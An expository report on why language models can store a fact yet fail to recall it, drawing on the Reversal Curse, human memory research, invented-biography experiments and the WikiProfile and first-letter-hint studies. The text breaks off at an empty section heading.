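# Knowing a fact but failing to use it in language models

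## What it means to store a fact and fail to use it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a very large collection of text enables it to state many facts, and people commonly use it to answer factual questions. But a model can store a fact, or have it in the document it is working from, and still give a wrong answer to a question that depends on it. Rewording the question may produce the right answer.

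*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave what has become the standard example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked who Tom Cruise's mother was, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Both questions rest on the same relation between the same two people. GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when the prompt itself states "A is B", so an inability to reverse a statement does not explain the failure. The paper adds that a slightly different prompt might have got better results, which makes it even harder to tell what the model had stored.

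### How a model comes to hold a fact

Models handle text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at between 50,000 and 200,000 of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) has an example that is also a fact: after "The capital of Germany is", the model should predict "Berlin". If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a passage, multiplying the model's predictions together gives the probability of the whole passage:

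P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends only on earlier tokens, so the order in which a text gives its information affects the model in a way it would not affect, say, a database of countries and capitals.

The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two processing nodes in the network. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run it over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the actual next token, computes a penalty (the negative logarithm of that probability), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

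No step in this process writes "Berlin" into a field marked "capital of Germany". After enough passages about Germany, the weights give "Berlin" a high probability in the places where such passages would continue with it, and that is all that anyone can safely mean by saying that the fact is in the weights. Nor does the process promise to put any particular fact there. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, noted that the training objective gives no guarantee about which facts a model will learn. ("Parameters" is, for present purposes, another word for weights.)

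After pretraining, a model mostly continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Researchers also use fine-tuning to teach a model invented facts, so that they know exactly which wording the model was trained on and can rule out that it learned the facts elsewhere.

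A language model's weights do not change after training ends. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that a model in use applies what it has learned without learning more. If GPT-4 answers one question about the Cruise family and fails another a minute later, its weights were the same both times.

Most systems sample each token at random in proportion to its probability, so they do not always output the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors more probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a one-token answer with a probability of 30% appears in about three out of ten attempts, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

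### Two places for a fact, two reasons for a wrong answer

Besides its weights, a model has its context, which is the text supplied in the current request, including the question and any accompanying documents. The context window is the maximum length of this text. The weights are the same for every request, whereas the context is new each time. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) makes the same distinction in its subtitle, between "parametric" and "non-parametric" memories. Non-parametric memory is text that a system looks up and gives to the model.

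To find out what the weights hold, a researcher has to keep the answer out of the context. Roberts and colleagues named this closed-book question answering, after exams in which students must rely on what they have memorised. A model with a search tool or an attached document is like a student in an open-book exam, who may consult the sources. From here on, questions about facts in the weights are closed-book unless otherwise stated.

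Many current models also work through a problem in writing before they answer. Early users prompted models to do this and called it "chain of thought"; developers now train models to do it. This report calls both versions thinking. A model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. When it writes down a fact from its weights while thinking, the fact is then also in the context, where later steps can use it.

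A model can answer wrongly because a fact is missing or because the fact is there but the model fails to use it. This applies both to facts in its context and to facts in its weights. Anyone with the context can search it to see whether it contains the fact. The weights cannot be searched this way because they are numbers with no index, and outsiders cannot even inspect the weights of the best-known commercial models. Whether a fact is in the weights has to be inferred from the model's behavior, which is unreliable evidence because the model can fail to use a fact it has stored.

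### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists have faced the same problem in studying human memory. Someone who hears a long list of familiar words and tries to repeat it will miss some. The missing words may be gone from memory, or they may still be there but the person cannot retrieve them. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if it is in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Their experiment shows how to tell the two apart from behavior alone.

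High-school students in the Toronto area listened to recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, and the analysis covered 929 of them. The words were grouped by category, and each group followed its category name, so students might hear "weapons" and then "bomb" and "cannon". They had to remember the words but not the category names. For the test, half of each class got a sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got a sheet with the category names printed on it. No student knew beforehand which sheet to expect. Both halves had been treated identically until then, so on average they must have had the same words in memory.

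The students with the category names recalled more words than those with blank sheets. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words and those with blank sheets about 16. The students with blank sheets then took a second test with the category names in front of them, and on nearly every list they recalled words they had missed a few minutes before.

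A category name might help simply by prompting a lucky guess, since many people will say "bomb" if asked for a weapon. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing would help from published norms on which words people associate with which categories. On a 24-word list where the category names gave only a small advantage, guessing would have added about 0.16 of a word per student, but the actual advantage was more than ten times as large. They concluded that one cannot infer what people's memories contain from a test of what they can retrieve.

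They used cues instead of a recognition test, in which the person sees the word and says whether it was on the list, because recognition supplies the item itself. A recognition test therefore only partly shows whether the person had enough in memory to produce the word. For models, recall likewise means producing a fact from the weights in answer to a question, with no options or documents supplied, while recognition means picking the right answer from several options.

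In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for language models. An empty shelf is a fact missing from the weights, and a lost key is a fact that is stored in the weights but not brought out by the question. The 1966 experiment kept storage fixed, varied only the test conditions, and attributed any reliable difference to access. This method suits models rather well. It is even cleaner with them than with students, because the same weights can be tested on both versions of a question in separate requests, and the first attempt does not affect the second.

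Tulving and Pearlstone knew that every student had heard every word. Models are harder to study in this respect, because outsiders seldom know what text a commercial model was trained on, and a sentence in that text may have left nothing usable behind. Researchers therefore need a working definition, and this report uses a behavioural one: a fact is stored (papers often say "encoded") if some test under favourable conditions shows that the weights hold it. One good test can show that a fact is stored, but repeated failures can't quite show that it is absent, since somebody might yet find a better cue.

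### Four gaps between having a fact and using it

Researchers have studied four forms of the failure most closely. In each, the way the model encountered the fact differs from the way it is later asked for it. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a plain-language account of the same research, Calderon and Yona (2026) describe recall as tied to the conditions under which the model learned the fact. This description is useful for understanding the three forms in which the fact is stored in the weights, and it can be stretched to cover the one in which the fact is in the context.

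A model may fail to use a fact when a question reverses the order of the training text. Suppose the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question follows that order and asks where Oasis first played. A reverse question asks for the item that came first, in this case which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The Cruise case appears to be of this kind, if, as seems likely, texts usually name the film star first and the mother second. The line between absent and out of reach is also easiest to dispute here. Someone could argue that if the weights lead from Oasis to the Boardwalk but not back, they contain only half of the fact, and the other half is missing.

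Almost any question about a rare fact is likely to be worded in a way that is unfamiliar to the model. A fact that appears in only two training documents has been worded in at most a few ways, whereas one that appears in thousands has been worded in many. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) includes the sample question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counts the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The "long tail" is information that appears rarely or only once. Far fewer documents mention Cecco Angiolieri, a poet from Siena and a contemporary of Dante's, so the same question about him is more likely to be in a wording the model hasn't seen with that fact.

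**Combination.** In one prompt from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), the model must name the spouse of the author of the novel *The Train Was on Time*. The author is Heinrich Böll, and his spouse was Annemarie Böll. A model may well have seen these two facts in unrelated documents. It must combine them to answer, which makes this a two-hop question. The name that links them, Heinrich Böll, is called the bridge entity and does not appear in the question. A model can write the bridge entity down if it thinks before answering, but not if it has to answer immediately.

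The last gap concerns the position of a fact in the context. Suppose a model is given a long contract and asked, "How much notice must the tenant give?" The same clause, with the same wording, could appear on the first page or somewhere in the middle. Barolo notes that material at the beginning or end of a context often receives more attention than material in the middle. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the other tokens in its context when it processes each one. Even if the whole contract fits in the context window, the model may not use every page equally well.

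### Why one accuracy score cannot separate the causes

The usual way to measure what a model knows is to ask it a few thousand questions and report the percentage it gets right. Let *s* be the share of the tested facts that the model stores, *r* the share of those stored facts that it recalls when asked, and *g* the share of the remaining facts that it gets right anyway, by guessing or by working them out from other things. Then

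accuracy = *s* · *r* + (1 − *s*) · *g*

A model's test score depends on the share of facts it stores, the share of those it recalls, and how often it guesses correctly, so the score alone can't determine all three. Even ignoring guessing, a model that stores 60% of the facts and recalls all of them gets the same 60% score as a model that stores 96% and recalls 62.5% of those.

Missing facts and failures of recall need different fixes, though. Calderon and colleagues associate fixing the first with changes to pretraining, such as a larger model or broader data, and fixing the second with later training that improves the use of stored facts. More data might help Model A a lot. If Model B stored every fact in the test but still recalled the same share of stored facts, its score would rise only from 60% to 62.5%.

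Guessing raises scores on factual questions. Florence is a decent guess for the birthplace of any medieval Italian poet, so a model that gives it for Dante provides little evidence that it has stored the fact. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to memory. Roberts and colleagues found a model marked wrong for naming an actress as Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew when the answer sheet had Kate Mulgrew. Training may also teach a model to withhold answers. Berglund and colleagues raise the possibility that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, in which case some of its failures on questions about celebrities' families would be refusals and have little to do with recall.

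Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the one number more precise. To separate *s* from *r*, an evaluator has to ask about each fact in at least two ways, once with as much help as possible short of giving the answer away, and once as an ordinary user would ask.

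## How training makes a fact recallable

Training can store the same fact in more than one way, and some of those ways leave the model unable to recall it when asked an ordinary question. The difference is easier to see after tracing how a model answers a question correctly.

### What happens when recall works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each vector in two steps. In the attention step, parallel units called heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

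new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so any information it uses about earlier words has to reach that position through attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, like "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute.

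The process starts at the subject, where the vector at the last token ("Music") gathers information about the subject layer by layer. The researchers converted this vector into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%, so the early MLPs supply most of this information.

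Meanwhile, the relation reaches the last position. The researchers blocked the last position from attending to particular words, a few layers at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer. Blocking the words outside the subject cut that probability by 35–45%, and blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%. The subject mattered at later layers than the other words did, which means the last position already holds the relation when the subject's information arrives.

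Attention then extracts the attribute. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top token in at least one update that attention added to the last position. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the vector at "Music" gathers attributes before the prompt specifies which one is needed. If the weights do not produce "Apple" in response to the name, attention cannot extract it.

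### What later work has revised

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still call this the canonical picture, but other researchers have found that recall is more complicated. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8b produces the answer by adding several weak contributions. Some heads promote the subject's attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt, so they boost "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Others respond to the relation and promote many countries at once. The correct answer scores highest because both kinds of head promote it.

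A model can also answer correctly without recalling the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish, as Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* When they separated such cases from exact recall, they found that the middle-layer MLPs were still important for exact recall, while guesses and rules of thumb depended on later MLPs at the last token.

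The location of facts seems to vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention steps contributed more in Qwen models. However, in one of their three tests, corrupting the attention steps in Qwen barely changed the result until they used a harsher method that blocked the output completely.

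In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) question the idea that MLPs work as a lookup table. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's vector came to hold all of its attributes added together, and the MLP selected the one that the relation called for. The researchers then froze the MLP and rewrote the subject vectors to encode a new set of facts. The MLP still selected many of the right attributes, so it can't have been a lookup table of the old facts. When the vectors had too few dimensions to keep the attributes separate, 78–84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. In five pretrained models, the researchers could also read attributes from the subject's vector with a linear calculation, most easily in layers 50–80% of the way through the model. That evidence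 is only correlational, and they did not test whether rewriting the subject vectors would change the facts those models recalled.

These accounts differ on which component holds the facts, but in all of them a model can recall a fact exactly only if the subject's name brings up the attribute, a link that training doesn't always create.

### The invented biographies

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied how the link forms by inventing 100,000 people, so that a model could not have learned about them elsewhere. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A biography gave each attribute in a separate sentence, based on one of about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and a later sentence gives her employer as Meta Platforms.

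They trained a small GPT-2-style model, with 124 million weights, only on these biographies, going over them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning showed the model the question format, but the model could have learned the facts about the test group only from their biographies.

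In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the attributes always came in the same order. The model memorized these texts almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where an attribute began, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. But its accuracy on questions about the test group averaged 9.7%. Most of that came from birth dates, which always came straight after the name and scored 33%, and from lucky guesses about work cities, where always answering New York would have scored 13.7%. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes over the data. After full fine-tuning, the models answered almost perfectly about people in the fine-tuning set, so they had no trouble with the question format.

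The facts count as stored because the model produces them when given the earlier sentences of the biography. The model also had enough space for them. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, or roughly 250 million bits for this model. The attributes of all 100,000 people take up less than 5 million bits.

Varying each person's biographies did help. Accuracy rose to 41% with five differently worded biographies per person that kept the attributes in a fixed order, to 70% with the original sentences shuffled into five different orders, and to 96.6% with five biographies that were both reworded and shuffled. Giving each person a single biography in a random order didn't help (4.4%), so shuffling helped only when the same person's attributes appeared in several orders.

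### What the fact attaches to

To find out what had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. They placed probes at six points in each biography, just before each attribute. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was only about 2% accurate until the words immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was nearly 100% accurate at the first point, when the text had given only the person's name. Another probe, given only the name, had high accuracy for the training sets that led to good question answering and low accuracy for the others.

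This happens because training rewards a correct prediction of the next token, whichever part of the earlier text the prediction relies on. In the fixed-order biographies, the employer always follows the birth date, birth city, university and major. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, so the date and city alone identify almost everyone. The model can therefore predict "Meta Platforms" by linking it to those two details instead of the name. A thousand more passes would strengthen this link, but a question that mentions only Anya Briar Forger would still contain neither detail.

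Shuffling the sentences makes this shortcut unreliable. When the employer happens to come first, only the name identifies the person, so the model has to link the employer to the name to predict it well. The model can then use that link to answer a question, because the question contains the name. Rewording likewise makes it harder to rely on the exact phrasing of the earlier sentences. Varying the text in these ways can replace the link the model has already found with one that helps it answer questions, while repeating the same text strengthens the existing link.

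However, a model can learn to recall a fact without seeing paraphrases of it if the training data includes paraphrases of similar facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, each with five varied biographies. Accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the fine-tuning questions were only about celebrities. Probes showed that the original people's attributes had become more closely attached to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied examples apparently need to resemble the texts containing the other facts. Internet text covers many real celebrities, so a commercial model is unlikely to fail as completely as the one trained only on single biographies.

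### Recalling a fact without being able to work with it

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li used the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. After fine-tuning, it could state nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of majors. They then fine-tuned it on questions that required one more step, such as whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. For majors, they gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. Half of the training examples stated the relevant attribute, such as "October", before the answer, and the other half gave only the answer.

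The table gives test accuracy after training on 50,000 people. The last two columns come from the same model.

| Task | Baseline | Trained only on direct answers | Trained on both kinds, answering directly | Trained on both kinds, writing the attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month was later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
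| Whose major was luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| By how much? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Although there are only twelve months to learn, direct answers about even months were still only 75.9% correct with 10,000 people in training. When asked which major was luckier, the same model was 99.6% correct if it wrote out the majors first and 55.0% correct if it did not. The model must therefore have stored both the majors and their luck scores, but it could not use them together before writing the majors down. Even after training on 2.5 million people, accuracy at comparing majors directly was barely above chance.

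Some models gave a person's full birth date correctly but failed when asked only for the year. The biographies always put the month and day before the year, so recalling the year may have depended on them, much as recalling the employer had depended on the earlier sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li also asked models to name a person given that person's attributes, and accuracy was near zero unless the training text had put attributes before the name.

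GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It gave the right birth date for 99% of a set of people with Wikipedia biographies. But when it had to say which of two people was born earlier without first writing out the dates, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Writing the dates out first fixed the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that the weakness is inherent in this kind of model and that making models larger won't remove it. Their latest examples are from GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024, and models several generations old are weak evidence for such a general claim.

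### Training that makes facts easier to recall

One remedy is to include questions and answers in pretraining instead of leaving them for fine-tuning. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on everyone's biographies together with questions about half of the people, its accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, accuracy was 77.7%. But questions made up 80% of the training entries, a much larger share than in normal pretraining. The model learned the facts from the questions first and only later connected them to the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass the test.

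Paraphrasing is more practical, since a small model can rewrite a document without already having its facts. But it works less well on real documents than on invented biographies. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a method in which the model proposes ways to study each document, such as making a timeline, connecting it to related facts or quizzing itself, and then writes a new study text for each. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on about 4 billion generated words per method. One test used 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the other covered information in companies' financial filings.

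| Training material | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, no mention of the test | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the source document in the context | 65.9% | 84.7% |

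The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading did, so coverage doesn't explain why Active Reading worked better. Lin and colleagues credit variety, because Active Reading's texts overlapped less in wording, while paraphrases of the same document soon became repetitive and stopped helping. They didn't test variety on its own, but Allen-Zhu and Li did control wording and order in their invented biographies, and their results make this explanation more plausible. Still, the extra training may have taught Llama new facts, made facts it already knew easier to recall, or both.

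The Wikipedia result also came from training that covered only the documents behind the test questions. When the researchers added up to 16 times as many other articles, recall of the tested facts dropped substantially. They restored it by using a much higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, and by mixing in a large share of ordinary pretraining text. It is still unclear why the ordinary text helped. They then generated a trillion tokens of study material from 6 million Wikipedia articles and used it to train WikiExpert-8B. This model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the full test from which the Wikipedia questions came, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama 8B and 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion weights. On Natural Questions, which asks about more commonly sought facts, the score rose only from 29.0% to 31.2%, so study material seems most useful for obscure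 facts.

### How far the small models can speak for large ones

Allen-Zhu and Li reproduced their main findings with up to 20 million invented people, models of about a billion weights, and the Llama and Mistral designs as well as GPT-2, so the results are not limited to one small model. But frontier models are hundreds of times larger, and even the Llama-written biographies are far more uniform than text about real people. The experiments are good evidence that a model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about it, and that varied training text can prevent this. However, their percentages can't be used to estimate how often this failure occurs in a commercial model.

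Calderon and colleagues ran a comparable test on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it supply the missing item, much as the biography's earlier sentences had prompted the small models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed this check for 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 25–33%. The recall test was demanding, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of them reverse questions.

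So the gap between completing a text and answering questions about it persists in much larger models, though it is milder. This is roughly what the results on invented biographies would lead us to expect for models that have seen many facts in varied wording and others in only a few wordings. Confirming the cause would require access to the models' training text.

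## Testing whether a missing answer is stored

A model that gets a question wrong may still have stored the fact. One sign of this is that it gets the question right with some help, such as the passage where the fact appeared, a list of options or the first letter of the answer. All of these give away information about the answer, so a good test also has to measure how well a model that never stored the fact would do with the same help.

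### Answering with and without the source passage

Calderon and colleagues' test, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first storage task, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off after the words "along with bassist". In the second, the unfinished sentence becomes a question about the bassist's name, because a model trained to chat might continue the passage sensibly without naming anyone.

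Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, with one question in each pair worded much like Wikipedia and the other worded casually. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the 13, marked them all. If it marked *c* answers to a question as correct and *i* as incorrect, the grade for that question is

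g(q) = c / (c + i)

Partly correct answers and non-answers do not count either way. A model with six correct answers, one incorrect and one partly correct gets 6/7, or 0.86. It passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. The two definitions are then:

- **Stored:** the model passes at least one of the two passage tasks, without thinking.
- **Known:** the model passes all four recall questions.

Calderon and colleagues use these definitions to sort facts into five profiles. They leave out facts that a model knows without thinking but has not stored, which made up less than 0.5% of cases.

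| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
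| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

The earlier figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with 95–98% of facts stored but a quarter to a third not directly recalled, depend on these definitions. GPT-5 knew 62% of the facts, but most of the other 38% were stored too, since by WikiProfile's estimate only about 5% of all the facts were missing.

In Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published weights, the larger models stored more facts and could directly recall a larger share of the facts they had stored. That share rose from 6% in the model with 1 billion weights to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude from Gemma 3 that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall. Stored facts that the model could not directly recall did grow, from about 13% of all facts in the smallest model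 to 40% in the largest, but the smallest model had stored very little.

### One pass out of two, or four out of four

A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two passage tasks, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions. This produces a gap even for a model that is equally accurate on all six tasks. If a model passed each task for 90% of facts, independently of the others, 99% of facts would count as stored (1 − 0.1²) and 66% as known (0.9⁴). Gemini 3 Pro's figures were similar, at 98% and 72%.

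A model that has learned a fact well tends to pass every question about it, so its results on different questions are not independent. If GPT-5's results were independent, its 95% for storage would imply a pass rate of 78% on each task, and it would count as knowing only 38% of the facts. If they were perfectly correlated, it would count as knowing 95%. The actual figure was 62%, so an intermediate correlation could produce both of GPT-5's scores even if the tasks were equally difficult. The two scores can't establish on their own that recall is the harder part.

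The same arithmetic exaggerates differences between groups of facts. If passes were independent across tasks and the pass rate on each fell from 95% to 88%, the stored share would drop by about 1 point and the known share by about 21 points.

The paper's appendices include several checks, but none applies the same rule to storage and knowledge. Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, which makes every task harder to pass but still requires one pass for storage and four for knowledge. They also ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between Wikipedia-like and casual wording. Those tests compare how many facts a model gets right with each wording, so they could miss a model that gets different facts wrong but the same number right. GPT-5's results on the direct questions are more useful. It passed both for 83% of its stored facts, so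 dropping the reverse questions cuts the share it failed to recall from 35% to 17%.

Requiring four passes is a sensible way to decide whether a model knows a fact reliably, but it is a strict measure of recall. A model that answers three of the four questions about Love and Money correctly still counts as failing to recall the fact. Comparing the average pass rate on a single passage task with the average on a single recall question would be fairer. Still, the "stored" label seems to reflect a real difference, because models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had not directly recalled, but at most 20% of the facts that did not count as stored.

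### What the passage gives away

A passage might also help a model work out a fact it never stored, much as Astrid Lindgren's name suggests that she was born in Sweden. To try to prevent this, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject facts that were easy to guess, such as the country that follows "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". This and other checks left 12,031 of 33,709 candidates, and the final facts came from those. Turning thinking off for the passage tasks also gave the models less opportunity to infer answers.

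Some helpful passages probably got through anyway. One example of a suitable fact in the instructions to Gemini is that the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. The instructions include the caveat that the stadium's location hints at the Olympic Games.

The obvious control would be to run the passage tasks on facts a model cannot have seen, such as invented facts or events after its training. Calderon and colleagues report no such control. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of facts, so the passages alone do not make the answers obvious. But larger models are better at inference as well as storage, so they might pass by inferring answers they have not stored.

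For the strongest models, though, guessing would have to succeed very often to change the conclusion. If GPT-5 could infer half of the facts it had not stored, its 95% pass rate would mean that it had stored about 91%, and about 5% of all facts would have been wrongly counted as stored. The stored share would fall below 80% only if GPT-5 could infer more than three-quarters of the facts it had not stored. The unequal pass rules are a bigger problem than guessing for WikiProfile's estimate of how often recall fails.

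### Why picking the right option is weak evidence

Calderon and colleagues use multiple choice to interpret reverse questions, but not to decide whether a fact is stored. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can do on multiple-choice questions by picking the option that fits best. They gave six models 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word each one defined. The models, all with published weights, came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers reworded the definitions so that a model could not answer by matching an entry it had memorized.

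A model counted as failing to name a word only if it missed the word in all 21 attempts, one using the most probable token at each step and 20 sampled at a temperature of 1. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. Each word then appeared among four options, in four different orders, and counted as recognized if the model picked it at least three times. The models recognized 89% of the English words they had missed and 78% of the Chinese ones, compared with about 24% expected by chance.

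A model can often pass this test without having linked the definition to the word, so the results don't show that the models had stored nearly all of these words with their meanings. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a decoy, a real word that loosely fits the definition, four of the models consistently chose the decoy in 28–41% of cases. They chose the right answer 48–61 percentage points more often when it was there, so a loose fit doesn't explain all of their correct answers.

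Xia and colleagues then tried 500 rarer English words, such as "dittany" and "muntjac". The share of failed words that the models picked in all four orders rose from 84% to 94%, even though rarer words should be harder to recognize if recognition depends on having stored them. The wrong options for rare words tended to come from more distant subjects, which made them easier to rule out. In the original English set, recognized failures outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1, but this fell to 5.7 to 1 when all three wrong options closely overlapped the definition.

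The clearest case is multiplication. In three of four models, the same test labelled some two-digit products as recognized but not produced. A model can check which of four numbers is the right product without having stored it as a fact, so the label is weak evidence that the model remembers the product.

### A first letter after 21 failures

A hint gives away less than a list of options, because the model still has to produce the answer. Xia and colleagues returned to the words that the models had missed 21 times and supplied the first letter, or the first character in Chinese. The models would have produced a few of these words with more attempts, so the researchers also gave each model 20 new attempts without a hint. The table shows how often the word appeared in each condition.

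| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint helped in all 12 combinations of model and language. The first two conditions both require only one success in 20 attempts, whereas WikiProfile's two definitions use different rules. The comparison also uses the same words in each condition, so differences in difficulty between words can't explain the benefit.

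In one example, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B the definition of "unilateralism", and it answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word began with *u*, it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It never gave that answer in 20 fresh attempts without the hint, or when given a wrong letter. Earlier, when the researchers rejected its original answer and asked about its state of knowledge, it had said that it did not know the word. Asking models directly was generally unreliable, since they were about equally likely to report having a word on the tip of the tongue whether or not they could recognize it.

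A one-letter hint can also reveal words that multiple choice would miss. In English, the models produced 63% of the words they had previously failed to produce but had recognized in multiple choice, and 49% of those they had neither produced nor recognized. If producing a word after one letter is good evidence that it was stored, treating every unrecognized word as missing would have been wrong in many cases.

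Some definitions fit several words, so the first-letter hint might help only by telling the model which one the researcher wanted. To check this, three people reviewed the English definitions. For the 330 that at least two of them judged to have only one answer, the hint still added 50.5 points, almost the same as in the full set.

### Remembering the word or searching for one that fits

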